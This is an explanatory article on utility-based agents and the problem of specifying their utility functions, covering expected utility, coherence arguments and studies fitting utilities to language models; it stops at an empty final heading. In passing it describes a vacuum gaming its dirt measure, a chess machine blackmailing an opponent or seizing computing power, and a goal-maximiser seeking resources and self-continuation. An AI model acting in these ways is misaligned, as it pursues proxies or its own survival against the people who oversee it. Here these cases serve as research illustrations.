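# Utility-based agents and the problem of specifying their utility function

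## What a utility-based agent is

A utility-based agent is a system, usually a computer program, that assigns a number to each possible outcome of its actions and takes the action with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. The number is the outcome's *utility*, and the rule that assigns it is a *utility function*. Economists developed the idea to describe how a consistent person chooses, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it as a design for machines.

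The designers of a utility-based agent don't have to work out in advance what it should do in every situation. They assign numbers to outcomes to rank them, and the agent searches for the best action. But because the agent chooses actions only by these numbers, if the designers leave out something they care about, the agent will sacrifice it for any gain in utility, however small.

### Agents and performance measures

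Most of the vocabulary here comes from a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person with eyes and hands qualifies, as does a robot with cameras and motors or a program that reads keystrokes and prints to a screen. A *percept* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, the *percept sequence* is everything they have delivered so far, and an *action* is whatever the effectors do. The definition is deliberately loose enough to include even a clock, as a degenerate agent with no percepts, because Russell and Norvig intend it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

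Judging how well an agent does requires a standard, which Russell and Norvig call the *performance measure*. They insist that outside observers impose it, because some agents could not report on their own success and others would deceive themselves about it. For a machine that vacuums floors, the measure might be the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A better measure would also count the electricity it uses and the noise it makes. The period also matters, because a measure that covered only the first hour would favour a machine that starts fast and then idles.

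A *rational* agent takes, for each percept sequence, the action that it can expect to do best on the performance measure, given that sequence and any knowledge its designers built in. Rationality therefore depends on expected rather than actual success. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend is not acting irrationally, even if a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills him. But crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even if he never perceives the approaching truck, because he could have looked first and improved his prospects.

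An agent does not need to contain the performance measure. A calculator's square-root routine does its job perfectly without representing what counts as a good answer. The measure belongs to the people who judge the agent, and any number the agent computes for itself is separate from that measure.

### From reflexes to utilities

Russell and Norvig sort agent programs into four classes, and they use an automated taxi to show what each class adds.

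A *simple reflex agent* matches the current percept against a list of rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake." This works when a single camera image shows whether the car is braking. With older cars it may not, because telling brake lights from tail lights can require comparing two consecutive frames. An *agent that keeps track of the world* therefore stores an internal state, which it updates using knowledge of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions affect it. The agent can then account for a car in the next lane that its sensors are not currently detecting.

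To decide which way to turn at a junction, an agent driving a passenger needs to know the destination as well as the traffic. A *goal-based agent* has a description of the situations it should bring about and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to one of them. This makes it slower than a reflex agent but far more flexible. Designers can send it somewhere new by changing its goal, whereas they would have to rewrite a reflex agent's rules for every turn. If rain makes the brakes less effective, the goal-based agent updates that one fact and its driving changes accordingly.

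A goal only divides outcomes into success and failure. Many routes get the taxi to its destination, and all of them satisfy the goal equally, even if some are quicker, safer or cheaper. A *utility-based agent* instead rates outcomes on a scale, using a utility function that maps each state of the world, or each sequence of states, to a real number. Russell and Norvig describe two situations in which this helps. When goals conflict, as speed and safety do, the function specifies how much of one to give up for the other. When the agent could aim at several goals but can't be sure of reaching any of them, it can weigh the importance of each against the chance of reaching it. A utility-based agent has more work to do, though, because it has to compare plans, while a goal-based agent can stop at the first one that succeeds.

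Game-playing programs are the classic example. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described machines that put numerical weights on the pieces gained or lost and on their mobility, added up the result for each legal move, and played the move with the highest total. More advanced machines adjusted the weights based on which past games they had won. He reported that such a machine could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

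### The decision rule, with an example

When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it needs a way to score the action itself. The usual rule takes the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

Here *a* is an action, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, and EU(*a*) is the action's *expected utility*. The agent computes EU for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. In their Berkeley course slides, *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song call this the principle of maximum expected utility. A set of axioms about consistent preferences justifies averaging rather than combining the numbers in some other way.

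Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel across town. Its designers score a successful delivery as 100 points minus 2 per minute, and a failed delivery as 0. Route A takes 10 minutes and always works. Route B takes 6 minutes, but the robot gets stuck and fails one time in ten.

| Route | Minutes | Chance of delivery | Utility if delivered | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 80 | 1.0 × 80 = 80 |
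| B | 6 | 90% | 88 | 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 0 = 79.2 |

The robot takes route A by a narrow margin. Route B saves four minutes, which is worth 8 points, but its risk of failure subtracts 8.8. The robot would switch to B if B failed less often than one time in eleven.

A robot with only a goal would handle the same choice badly. The lecture chapter *Decisions under Uncertainty*, in which a robot chooses between a short way past some stairs and a longer way with less risk of an accident, represents a simple goal as a utility function with two values, 1 where the goal holds and 0 where it does not. Expected utility is then the probability of success. Route A scores 1 and route B scores 0.9, so the robot still chooses A, but it would choose A even if A lasted 45 minutes and B failed one time in a thousand. It would be indifferent between two routes that were certain to succeed, one taking 10 minutes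 and the other 40. A goal-based agent can use probabilities to prefer the safer plan, but it has no way to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth.

Designers who write down a utility function have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, as well as the ranking. Arbital's *Utility function* explains that a utility function carries information only about these relative sizes, so adding 5 to every utility, or doubling them all, changes no decisions. Squaring the robot's utilities does change its decision. Delivery in six minutes still beats delivery in ten, and both still beat failure, but route A now scores 6,400 and route B scores 0.9 × 7,744, or about 6,970, so the robot chooses the riskier route B.

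Utility only measures how strongly an agent favours one outcome over another. Arbital also warns against the common mistake of treating it as something the agent collects. The robot, for example, does not deliver parcels in order to get points.

### Utility, reward, loss and objective

Machine learning has several terms similar to "utility function". An *objective function* gives the number that an optimisation procedure is meant to raise or lower. A *loss* or *cost function* measures error, which the procedure is meant to lower. A *reward function* is used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It gives a number at each step, and the learning algorithm is designed to raise the sum. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats all of these as roughly equivalent apart from the direction. This is correct as far as the arithmetic goes, since minimising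 a loss is the same as maximising its negative.

Translating between a utility function and a reward function still takes care. A natural reward function for the delivery robot would subtract 2 points each minute and add 100 on delivery. For a successful trip, the sum matches the utility function. For a trip that fails after six minutes, the sum is −12, where the utility function gives 0, so the expected score of route B drops from 79.2 to 78. The choice of route stays the same, but slightly different numbers could change it.

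A larger difference is when the function is used. The delivery robot uses its utility function every time it picks a route. In machine learning, the designers use the loss or reward function during training to adjust the system's many numerical parameters, and the finished system can then run without it. Training selects for behaviour that scored well in the situations that came up, but it does not guarantee that the finished system computes or pursues the reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems do either.

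### True utility, proxy utility and the specification problem

Three things can therefore differ. The *true utility* is the function that would rank outcomes as the designers want them ranked; usually nobody has written it down. The *proxy utility* is the function they do write down, or train the system on. The third is whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. Rudner and Toner make nearly the same distinctions, which they call the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and illustrate them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug arrives in reasonable time and nothing breaks. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use. This covers only observed behaviour; what a system is pursuing must be inferred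 from that behaviour, and the inference can be mistaken.

*Misspecification* is any difference between the true and the proxy utility that changes how some outcomes rank. The delivery robot's utility function probably contains two examples. It gives 0 to every failure, so leaving the parcel on the wrong doorstep counts the same as knocking down a pedestrian. It also scores a delivery after 51 minutes at −2, below the 0 for failing, so a robot delayed that long would score higher by abandoning the parcel. The designers presumably want late parcels delivered. Neither fault affects the choice between routes A and B, so a test on those two routes would not reveal them.

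The *specification problem* is the problem of writing or training a proxy that agrees with the true utility wherever the agent's choices might make a difference between them matter. In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately create a gap between the two and measure it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of small simulated environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. The paper classes a task as a specification problem if the two functions differ, and as a robustness problem if they coincide and the difficulty lies elsewhere, for instance in an adversary or a change of conditions. Designers of a deployed system have no second function to check against, because if they could write it down, they would have given it to the agent.

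Chess is an exception only while the agent can do nothing except move pieces. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) observe that a player cares about the queen only as a means of winning, so a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures everything the player wants. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (4th ed., 2020) gives the example of a chess machine that can act beyond the board and might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. A function that rewards only winning would not penalize either action.

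Utility functions are harder to specify outside games. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that a self-driving car whose sole objective is safety should stay in the garage, since every road carries some risk. Once the car also has to make progress, somebody must decide how much risk to accept to save a minute, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger on board. In other cases, designers cannot directly observe what they care about. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the examples of teacher effectiveness, which people have to infer from student ratings, and the risk that an offender will reoffend, which they have to infer from rearrests. An agent that optimises such a measure may not improve the outcome it is meant to track.

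In the warning that later writers quote most, Wiener said that if people cannot step in once a fast machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The stock illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and found that his food did too. *Goodhart's law* is the corresponding observation about measurement, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, Russell and Norvig note that if a vacuum cleaner is measured by the dirt it collects, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than judging cleanliness.

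The harm from a misspecified utility function depends on what the agent can do and how soon someone notices the fault. Rudner and Toner judged in 2021 that systems confined to narrow, well-defined tasks were unlikely to do major damage this way, because people would often catch the fault quickly and the losses would be limited when they didn't. They worried more about faults that stay hidden in testing and appear only at scale or after a long time. In a simulator, developers can reset the system, correct the function and run it again, but by the time they correct a deployed system, it has already acted on the mistake.

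## Expected-utility maximisation and what it assumes

Averaging utilities by probability is only one way to score a risky action. The designers of the delivery robot could instead have scored each route by its worst outcome, or by its most likely one. The usual argument for averaging relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They showed that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

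### The four axioms

The conditions, or axioms, concern preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of delivery in six minutes and a 10% chance of failure.

*Completeness* requires that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A manager violates it if she cannot rank a late parcel against a damaged one but does not consider them equally bad.

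*Transitivity* requires preferences to form a single order. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must also prefer tea to juice.

*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and prefers having B for certain to some other gamble between them. Suppose a woman prefers £20 to £10, and £10 to a broken leg. Continuity implies that she would give up a certain £10 for a gamble on £20 if the risk of breaking her leg were small enough. People take a similar risk when they cross a busy road to save a few pounds.

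*Independence* requires that if an agent prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both does not change the preference. Suppose a diner prefers pizza to curry. If a coin toss will give her the dish she chooses on heads and soup on tails, she should still choose pizza, because she gets soup on tails either way.

Many people violate independence, and the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. Many people choose £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. In both pairs, the options differ only in 11% of cases, where one pays £1 million and the other has a 10 in 11 chance of paying £5 million and otherwise pays nothing. The other 89% is the same for both options in a pair, so under independence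 it should not affect the choice. No utility function produces both choices. Economists have since built other theories to describe how people choose, but many still treat the axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose.

### From gambles to numbers

The axioms also provide a way to measure utility, called the *standard gamble*. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the agent is offered a choice between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of *p* at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

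The delivery robot's best outcome is delivery in six minutes, and its worst is failure. If the designers are indifferent between a certain delivery in ten minutes and a gamble between these two outcomes with *p* = 10/11, the ten-minute delivery has a utility of about 0.91. Multiplying by 88 gives 80, the figure in the original function. Route B is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes with *p* = 0.9, so its expected utility is slightly lower than route A's.

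The proof of the theorem also uses standard gambles. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each outcome in a prospect with the standard gamble that is equally good. After these replacements, every prospect is a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The overall chance of the best outcome is the average of the *p* values, weighted by the original probabilities, and this average is the expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

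The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, since shifting or rescaling every utility changes no decisions. The theorem also shows that if a function U represents an agent's preferences in this way, the only other functions that do so have the form *a*U + *b*, where *a* is positive. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

Utility also need not be proportional to money. A person who prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing can satisfy every axiom. If her utility is the square root of the amount in pounds, the certain £50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a version that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices among actions.

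### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes how to act on preferences under risk, but it puts almost no limit on what an agent may prefer. A robot that prefers smashed parcels to delivered ones can satisfy all four axioms. A robot with a misspecified utility function can also satisfy them, and it will consistently pursue the wrong ranking.

Standard gambles can help designers find such mistakes. The robot's function gives a 51-minute delivery a utility of −2, which is worse than failure. If the designers are indifferent between that delivery and a 30% chance of a six-minute one, they value it at about 26. This method finds the mistake only if someone thinks to ask about 51-minute deliveries.

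The theorem is also compatible with many ways of building an agent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) distinguishes the claim that a system contains a utility function and calculates with it from the claim that it merely behaves as if it did. The theorem supports only the second claim, which is easy to satisfy. For any sequence of actions, an observer can write down a utility function that those actions maximise, by giving positive utility to each of them and zero to everything else.

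### The argument from exploitation

Some researchers have nevertheless used the axioms to predict how advanced AI will behave. Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. They argue that if an agent violates the axioms, another party can offer it a series of trades that it will accept but that are certain to leave it worse off. Developers and competitors will eliminate systems that lose in this way. They conclude that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

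The series of trades is a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time it swaps an item for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pence.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and 1p | banana | 99p |
| 2 | banana and 1p | carrot | 98p |
| 3 | carrot and 1p | apple | 97p |

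The agent now has the apple it started with and three pence less. Because its preferences have not changed, it will accept the same trades again, and after 33 rounds it has a penny left.

Bales rejects every step of this argument. He points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some catastrophe, a penny to avoid a 1% chance, a penny to avoid a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. This looks unwise, but the agent gets a reduction in risk for each penny, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss. A defender of the argument could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which Bales thinks is worth taking seriously.

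He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid money pumps where they do exist. Company boards often decide by majority vote. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X, so that the board's preferences run in a circle even though each member's are consistent. Firms keep voting this way despite strong competition. Bales admits that the comparison is rough, but there are more direct reasons for doubt. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. Someone in that position could often cheat a perfectly consistent agent too, by feeding it false information. Exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed model of the world also takes more computation than any real system has, and developers could put the effort needed for consistency into making the system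 better at its job.

These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that training and competition may push systems towards approximate consistency, especially in common situations where inconsistency would put them at a disadvantage.

An observer would learn little from knowing that an agent was fully consistent. Even the fruit trader's behaviour fits a utility function that values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Rohin Shah made this objection in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks histories of the world by whether the robot twitches in them, so it satisfies the axioms without having any plans that people need to worry about.

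Katja Grace replied in 2021 that the argument still matters, because an agent that already has rough goals and corrects its inconsistencies as it finds them will come to pursue those goals more systematically. Bales adds that the theory becomes informative once we have reason to restrict the possible utility functions. If utility depends only on the fruit and money the agent ends up with, the three trades are clearly a mistake. If a system's utility is the number of chess games won, at any time and place and with no upper limit, the system has a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. These predictions depend much more on the content of the utility function than on the axioms, so researchers need evidence about the goals that training produces to support them.

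### The case for incomplete preferences

Some researchers would deliberately give up the completeness axiom. An agent with incomplete preferences has *gaps*, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £1 to its salary, but a person torn between a career in law and one in music will usually still be torn if the law career pays £1 more.

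An agent with gaps in its preferences seems open to exploitation. Let A be the law career, A− the same career with £1 less, and B the music career. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and swaps it for B, since it has no preference against doing so. It then swaps B for A− for the same reason, and has lost £1.

Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) gives a rule that lets the agent avoid the guaranteed loss without ranking law against music. The agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it may keep B, but it must refuse A−. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, which is a modest requirement for a computer.

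Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness still works, because he wants a model that predicts an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether the AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. An agent that takes B and then refuses A− behaves like one that prefers B to A−, so an observer of those two choices could not tell the two agents apart. The difference matters more to designers, since some proposals for agents that do not maximise expected utility depend on gaps in the agent's preferences.

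### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning also assumes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply this. It allows utility to depend in any way on the whole history, whereas a standard reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

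Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the missing condition in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). The hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth one about time. Suppose the same first step could come before two different futures. The fifth axiom requires that the step change the utility gap between those futures only by a discount factor, which may depend on the step. Utility then has the form

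U(first step, then the rest) = *r* + *γ* × U(the rest)

where *r* is the reward for the first step and *γ* is the discount factor.

A taste for variety violates this condition. A traveller who likes to alternate between beach and mountain holidays ranks next year's options differently depending on where she went this year. The designers of an agent with such preferences could fix this by including the last holiday in the description of the current state. This works for many goals, but it makes the set of states larger and learning slower.

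Different time preferences cause a similar problem. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Silviu Pitis considered an agent that serves several objectives with different discount factors. If two objectives start with equal weight and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights after three steps are 0.73 and 0.125, a ratio of nearly six to one. A Markovian reward with one discount factor cannot reproduce this shift, and an agent that resets the weights at each step will abandon its earlier plans. Pitis proved that no Markovian way of combining such objectives satisfies a set of plausible axioms. His alternative tracks the past with one extra parameter per objective.

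Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) identified three classes of task in which Markovian rewards cannot express most goals. Tasks in the first class combine several objectives in some way other than a weighted sum, for example by raising whichever total is lowest. Those in the second involve attitudes to risk, such as keeping the variance of the total reward small. Those in the third, which they call *modal* tasks, concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a designer might want a robot never to enter a room it could not leave. She could penalise each such room in a known building, but those penalties would not transfer to a new building.

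Some of these limits remain even when rewards depend on the past. An agent that penalises variance can violate the independence axiom, so even a utility function over complete histories may not represent its preferences.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Nobody gives language models, the systems behind chatbots, an explicit utility function for ranking states of the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models' choices fit one anyway. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. The main text counts 23 models, though an appendix lists 33.

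Because a model's answers vary, they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*². The predicted chance that the language model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by exactly the amount in the denominator, it is 84%.

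The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries as options, which tests the theorem more directly because an agent can rank guaranteed outcomes consistently without averaging by probability. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as models grew. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

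The most widely discussed result concerned the value of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve U = *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of saving *N* people, then calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to treat about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, such ratios are sensitive to differences in *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, a difference of 2.3*a* in *b* produces a ratio of ten to one.

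Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. Khan and colleagues concluded that the ranking depended heavily on the format of the question.

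Forced choice can still reveal indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often chose the same label, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for, so averaging over both orders turned those answers into a 50–50 split. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) formally requires that two labels for the same alternative receive equal probability. Another possible explanation for the neutral answers is that training taught GPT-4o to declare all lives equal, while its forced choices still favour some lives over others. The experiment with two scales cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that the exchange rates do not predict the model's answers when it can choose a neutral one.

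Another dispute is whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that several hidden rankings account for a model's choices better than a single one. In its experiments, open-weight models must choose between every pair of items in four datasets, covering populations, half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. If a model mixes several rankings, its overall choices could form a cycle, as the board's votes did, even when each ranking is consistent.

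A good fit also doesn't show whether the fitted utilities affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models and predicted held-back choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese as competition entries. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who could not see the promise compared the entries.

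The high-utility entries won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promised outcome had no detectable effect. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay raised the win rate. The test could detect differences in effort, since entries won 76.8% of comparisons when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well. Promising a harmful outcome lowered the win rate to 40.5% against entries with no promise.

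These results count against treating fitted utilities as general motives. They do not rule out an effect on choices closer to the original questions, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals. Zhou and Ackerman also left the newest frontier models out of their experiment because of the cost.

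## Turning goal progress and other criteria into one number

A standard gamble can put a number on any single outcome, but designers cannot run one for every outcome an agent might bring about. The delivery robot's trips differ in duration, electricity use, the condition of the parcel and the danger to people on the pavement. With ten levels of each, there are 10,000 kinds of trip. Designers therefore score each criterion, or *attribute*, separately and combine the scores with a formula. The standard method is *multi-attribute utility theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

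### Choosing and scaling the attributes

The designers first decide which attributes to include. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight for a self-driving car: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. If the designers forget an attribute, the agent will treat it as worthless. If two attributes overlap, the agent will count the same thing twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both penalize a dented bumper. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, then dropping the repairs because the penalty for repair bills already covers them.

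Some attributes are easy to name but hard to measure. Breaking traffic law can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. Passengers could rate their rides, but people report their own experience unreliably, and a survey after every trip would annoy them. Whether they use the service again might be a better measure.

The designers then give each attribute its own utility function, running from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. They can construct it using standard gambles that vary one attribute and hold the others fixed. The function can be nonlinear. For example, if most customers leave for work an hour after ordering, lengthening the wait from 50 to 65 minutes matters much more than lengthening it from 10 to 25.

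### Sums and products

The simplest way to combine the scores is the *additive* form, a weighted sum:

U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the score on attribute 1, *w*₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Another option is to multiply the scores. The choice can reverse a decision even when both attributes count equally, as with these two routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Sum (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | Product |
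|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The faster route has the higher sum because its 0.4 advantage in speed outweighs its 0.3 disadvantage in safety. But the balanced route has the higher product, because multiplying by a low safety score also reduces the value of the speed.

Keeney and Raiffa's theory includes a test for whether adding the scores for separate attributes is justified. The designers compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives a trip with the best speed and the best safety, and tails gives the worst of both. In the other, heads gives the best speed with the worst safety, and tails gives the reverse. Both tosses offer a 50% chance of the best speed and a 50% chance of the best safety, so they differ only in which levels occur together. If the designers are indifferent here and in every similar comparison, the attributes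 are *additively independent*, and a sum represents their preferences. If they think speed is worth little on a dangerous trip, they will choose the toss that might give both, and a sum would misrepresent their preferences.

A weaker condition is often more realistic. Speed is *utility independent* of safety if the designers' choices between gambles on speed stay the same at every fixed level of safety. If this also holds the other way round, the utility function has the form

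U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

In this formula, *w*₁ is the utility of a trip with the best speed and the worst safety. The formula reduces to the sum if the two weights add up to 1, and to the product if both are 0. With equal weights, the fast route wins when each weight is above about 0.27 and loses when it is below. The designers can therefore settle the matter by asking how good a trip would be if it were as fast and as dangerous as possible.

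The version for more than two attributes is the *multiplicative* form:

1 + *k*U = (1 + *kw*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kw*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *kw*ₙ*u*ₙ)

The constant *k* makes U equal 1 when every attribute is at its best, and as *k* approaches 0 the formula becomes the sum. The formula requires every group of attributes to be utility independent of the rest. If this condition doesn't hold, the designers have to redefine the attributes or assess combinations of levels directly.

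### Weights as exchange rates

When a utility function is a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one attribute the agent will give up for another. The delivery robot's original function gave 100 points for a delivery and subtracted 2 points per minute, so one delivery was worth 50 minutes.

When designers scale each attribute from 0 to 1, the meaning of its weight depends on the range they chose. Suppose they scale speed between 5 and 25 minutes, so that each minute is a twentieth of the scale. If they later raise the upper limit to 65 minutes, each minute becomes a sixtieth of the scale, and the same weight makes a minute worth a third as much. Asking people how important speed is compared with safety therefore gives unreliable weights, because their answers depend on the range they have in mind.

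*Swing weighting* avoids this by including each attribute's range in the question. The designers imagine a trip with every attribute at its worst and choose the one they would most like to raise to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it. If safety gets 100 and speed gets 40, dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.71 and 0.29. Designers can also adjust one attribute until two trips seem equally good, for example by finding how many extra minutes they would accept to halve the chance of a broken parcel.

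Health economists have obtained weights this way from the general public. In Slovenia, researchers described children's health on five dimensions with three levels each. About 1,300 adults chose between pairs of health states, which showed the relative importance of the dimensions. Another 210 adults answered *time trade-off* questions, such as whether they would prefer two years in full health or ten years in the worst state. These answers fixed the scale, with full health at 1 and death at 0. In the resulting sum, the worst level of pain subtracts 0.463 and the worst level of self-care subtracts 0.221. A child at the worst level on all five dimensions scores −0.691, which is below death. The researchers asked adults to take the standpoint of a ten-year-old, rather than asking children, partly because adults pay for the health service and partly because some of the questions concerned death.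 The weights therefore reflect what adults think is good for children, and children might have given different answers.

Answers to such questions can also be hard to interpret. Someone who is indifferent between £10 for certain and a 60% chance of £20 may value the second £10 less than the first, or she may value them equally but treat a 60% chance as if it were 50%. Her utility function explains her answer only in the first case.

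Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute of a drive in money, which makes separate weights unnecessary. Governments already do this for the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-ten-million chance of a death would add $1.16 to the cost of a trip. Someone still has to find out what people would pay for less familiar outcomes, such as a smoother ride.

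Designers can also put off choosing the weights. Some *multi-objective* learning methods train a set of behaviours for different trade-offs, and the operators pick one afterwards. This helps when the desired trade-off changes often, for example with the price of fuel, but the operators still have to choose a trade-off before the car sets off.

### When a limit replaces a weight

Some conditions don't fit well into a sum. For example, designers may want to count a drive as successful only if the car arrives and hits nothing on the way. They can multiply the rest of the utility by a *gate*, a factor that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A collision then makes the score 0, regardless of speed or comfort.

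Even with a gate, the agent may risk a collision for a faster, more comfortable ride. Suppose one route scores 0.9 for speed and comfort but carries a 1% chance of a collision, while another scores 0.85 and carries no risk. Their expected utilities are 0.891 and 0.85, so the agent takes the risk. To prevent this, the designers have to limit the probability of a collision. The agent then discards every action that exceeds the limit, say one in a million, and maximises utility among the rest. The limit cannot be zero, or the car will never drive. An agent that refused even the smallest increase in risk for any gain in speed would also violate the continuity axiom.

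A limit makes sense when the law sets one, or when the designers can name a level of risk they would reject but cannot say how to weigh smaller risks against other criteria. But a limit by itself treats all permitted risks alike. If the limit is one in a million, the agent has no reason to prefer a risk of one in ten million to one just under the limit unless safety also has a weight.

### Paying for progress

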